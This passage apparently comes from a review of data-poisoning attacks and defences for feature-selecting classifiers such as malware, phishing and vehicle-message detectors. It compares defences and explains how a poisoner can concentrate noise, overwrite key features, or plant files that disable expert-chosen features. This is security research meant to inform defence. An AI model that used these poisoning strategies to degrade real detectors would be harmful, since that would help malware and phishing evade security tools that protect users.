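The second term penalises movement away from the previous weights, and the matrix H makes the penalty larger in some directions than in others. Hu and Duan treat the choice of H as a zero-sum game against a poisoner with a limited budget for each dataset.

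The poisoner does the most damage by concentrating noise in the direction where the weights are most sensitive to the data. If one unit of noise moves the weights by 3 in one direction and by 1 in another, it does nine times as much damage in the first, measured by squared movement. The defence sets H to reduce the model's sensitivity to poisoned features. This resembles Sec-SVM's bound on the largest weight, but it limits how far the training data can move the weights, while Sec-SVM limits how far an altered input can move the score.

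The guarantee covers noise that averages zero and stays within a moderate budget. Hu and Duan proved that no choice of H can guarantee that learning always converges if the attacker can shift that average in a fixed share of the datasets. The poisoned data may then be statistically indistinguishable from a genuine change. If the attacker poisons only a few datasets, a separate check compares consecutive updates and rejects suspicious ones. Neither defence selects features, because the penalty pulls each weight towards its previous value rather than towards zero.

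In a third study, *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026), the attacker selects the features. The classifier detects false safety messages between vehicles. The attacker finds the features the classifier relies on most and overwrites them in 10 percent of the harmless messages on each compromised vehicle with values typical of malicious messages. The defender relabels or removes suspicious messages, which keeps the attack's success rate low, but does not change which features the classifier uses.

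| Defence | What it does | Does it select features? |
|---|---|---|
| Frederickson and colleagues | removes outliers before training | only through ordinary LASSO |
| Chen and colleagues | trims extreme products for each feature | yes |
| Nguyen and Tran | corrects outcomes that fit badly | yes |
| Ditzler and Prater | adds known weaknesses to LASSO's training | yes, as a form of LASSO |
| TRIM, SEVER and BayesClean | remove suspicious examples | no |
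| Huber regression | limits the influence of large errors | no |
| Hu and Duan | limit changes to the weights or reject updates | no |
| Sagduyu and colleagues | relabel or remove examples | no |

### A list that the poisoner cannot change

A defender can also choose features without using the training data. Gimenez and colleagues picked 40 features of Windows programs by hand, so poisoning the training set cannot replace them with features that are easier to change.

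Training still sets the weights from the poisoned data, however. In the earlier one-feature example, one added file with a value of 10 lowered the weight to zero. The feature would remain on an expert's list but have no effect on the classifier's output, as if a selector had dropped it. A fixed list therefore prevents a poisoner from adding features but not from disabling them. The attacks by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues show that poisoning can considerably damage a model whose features never change.

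How much poisoning helps a later evasion depends on which features were selected. If all of them are hard for an evader to change, then those that still have weight after poisoning will be hard to change too. The eight phishing features that Allagan and colleagues kept included one that is easy to change, the security certificate, and a poisoner could try to shift more of the weight onto it.

The monotonic classifiers of Gimenez and colleagues offer firmer protection. As long as training keeps the score from falling when a feature value rises, an attacker cannot disguise a flagged program by adding content to it, even if the training data are poisoned. But a poisoner may be able to lower a program's original score enough that the classifier never flags it.

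A poisoner can influence the list if the experts rely on samples that the poisoner could have supplied. Tong and colleagues identified conserved features by testing collected malware. Under their three-to-one rule, if ten files need a path, a poisoner could remove it from the list by planting 30 working malicious files that contain the path but do not depend on it.

Without expert knowledge, a defender could select features using a small set of trusted examples, then learn the weights from the full training set. The poisoner could still affect the weights, but not which features are selected. However, a small sample makes the selection less reliable.
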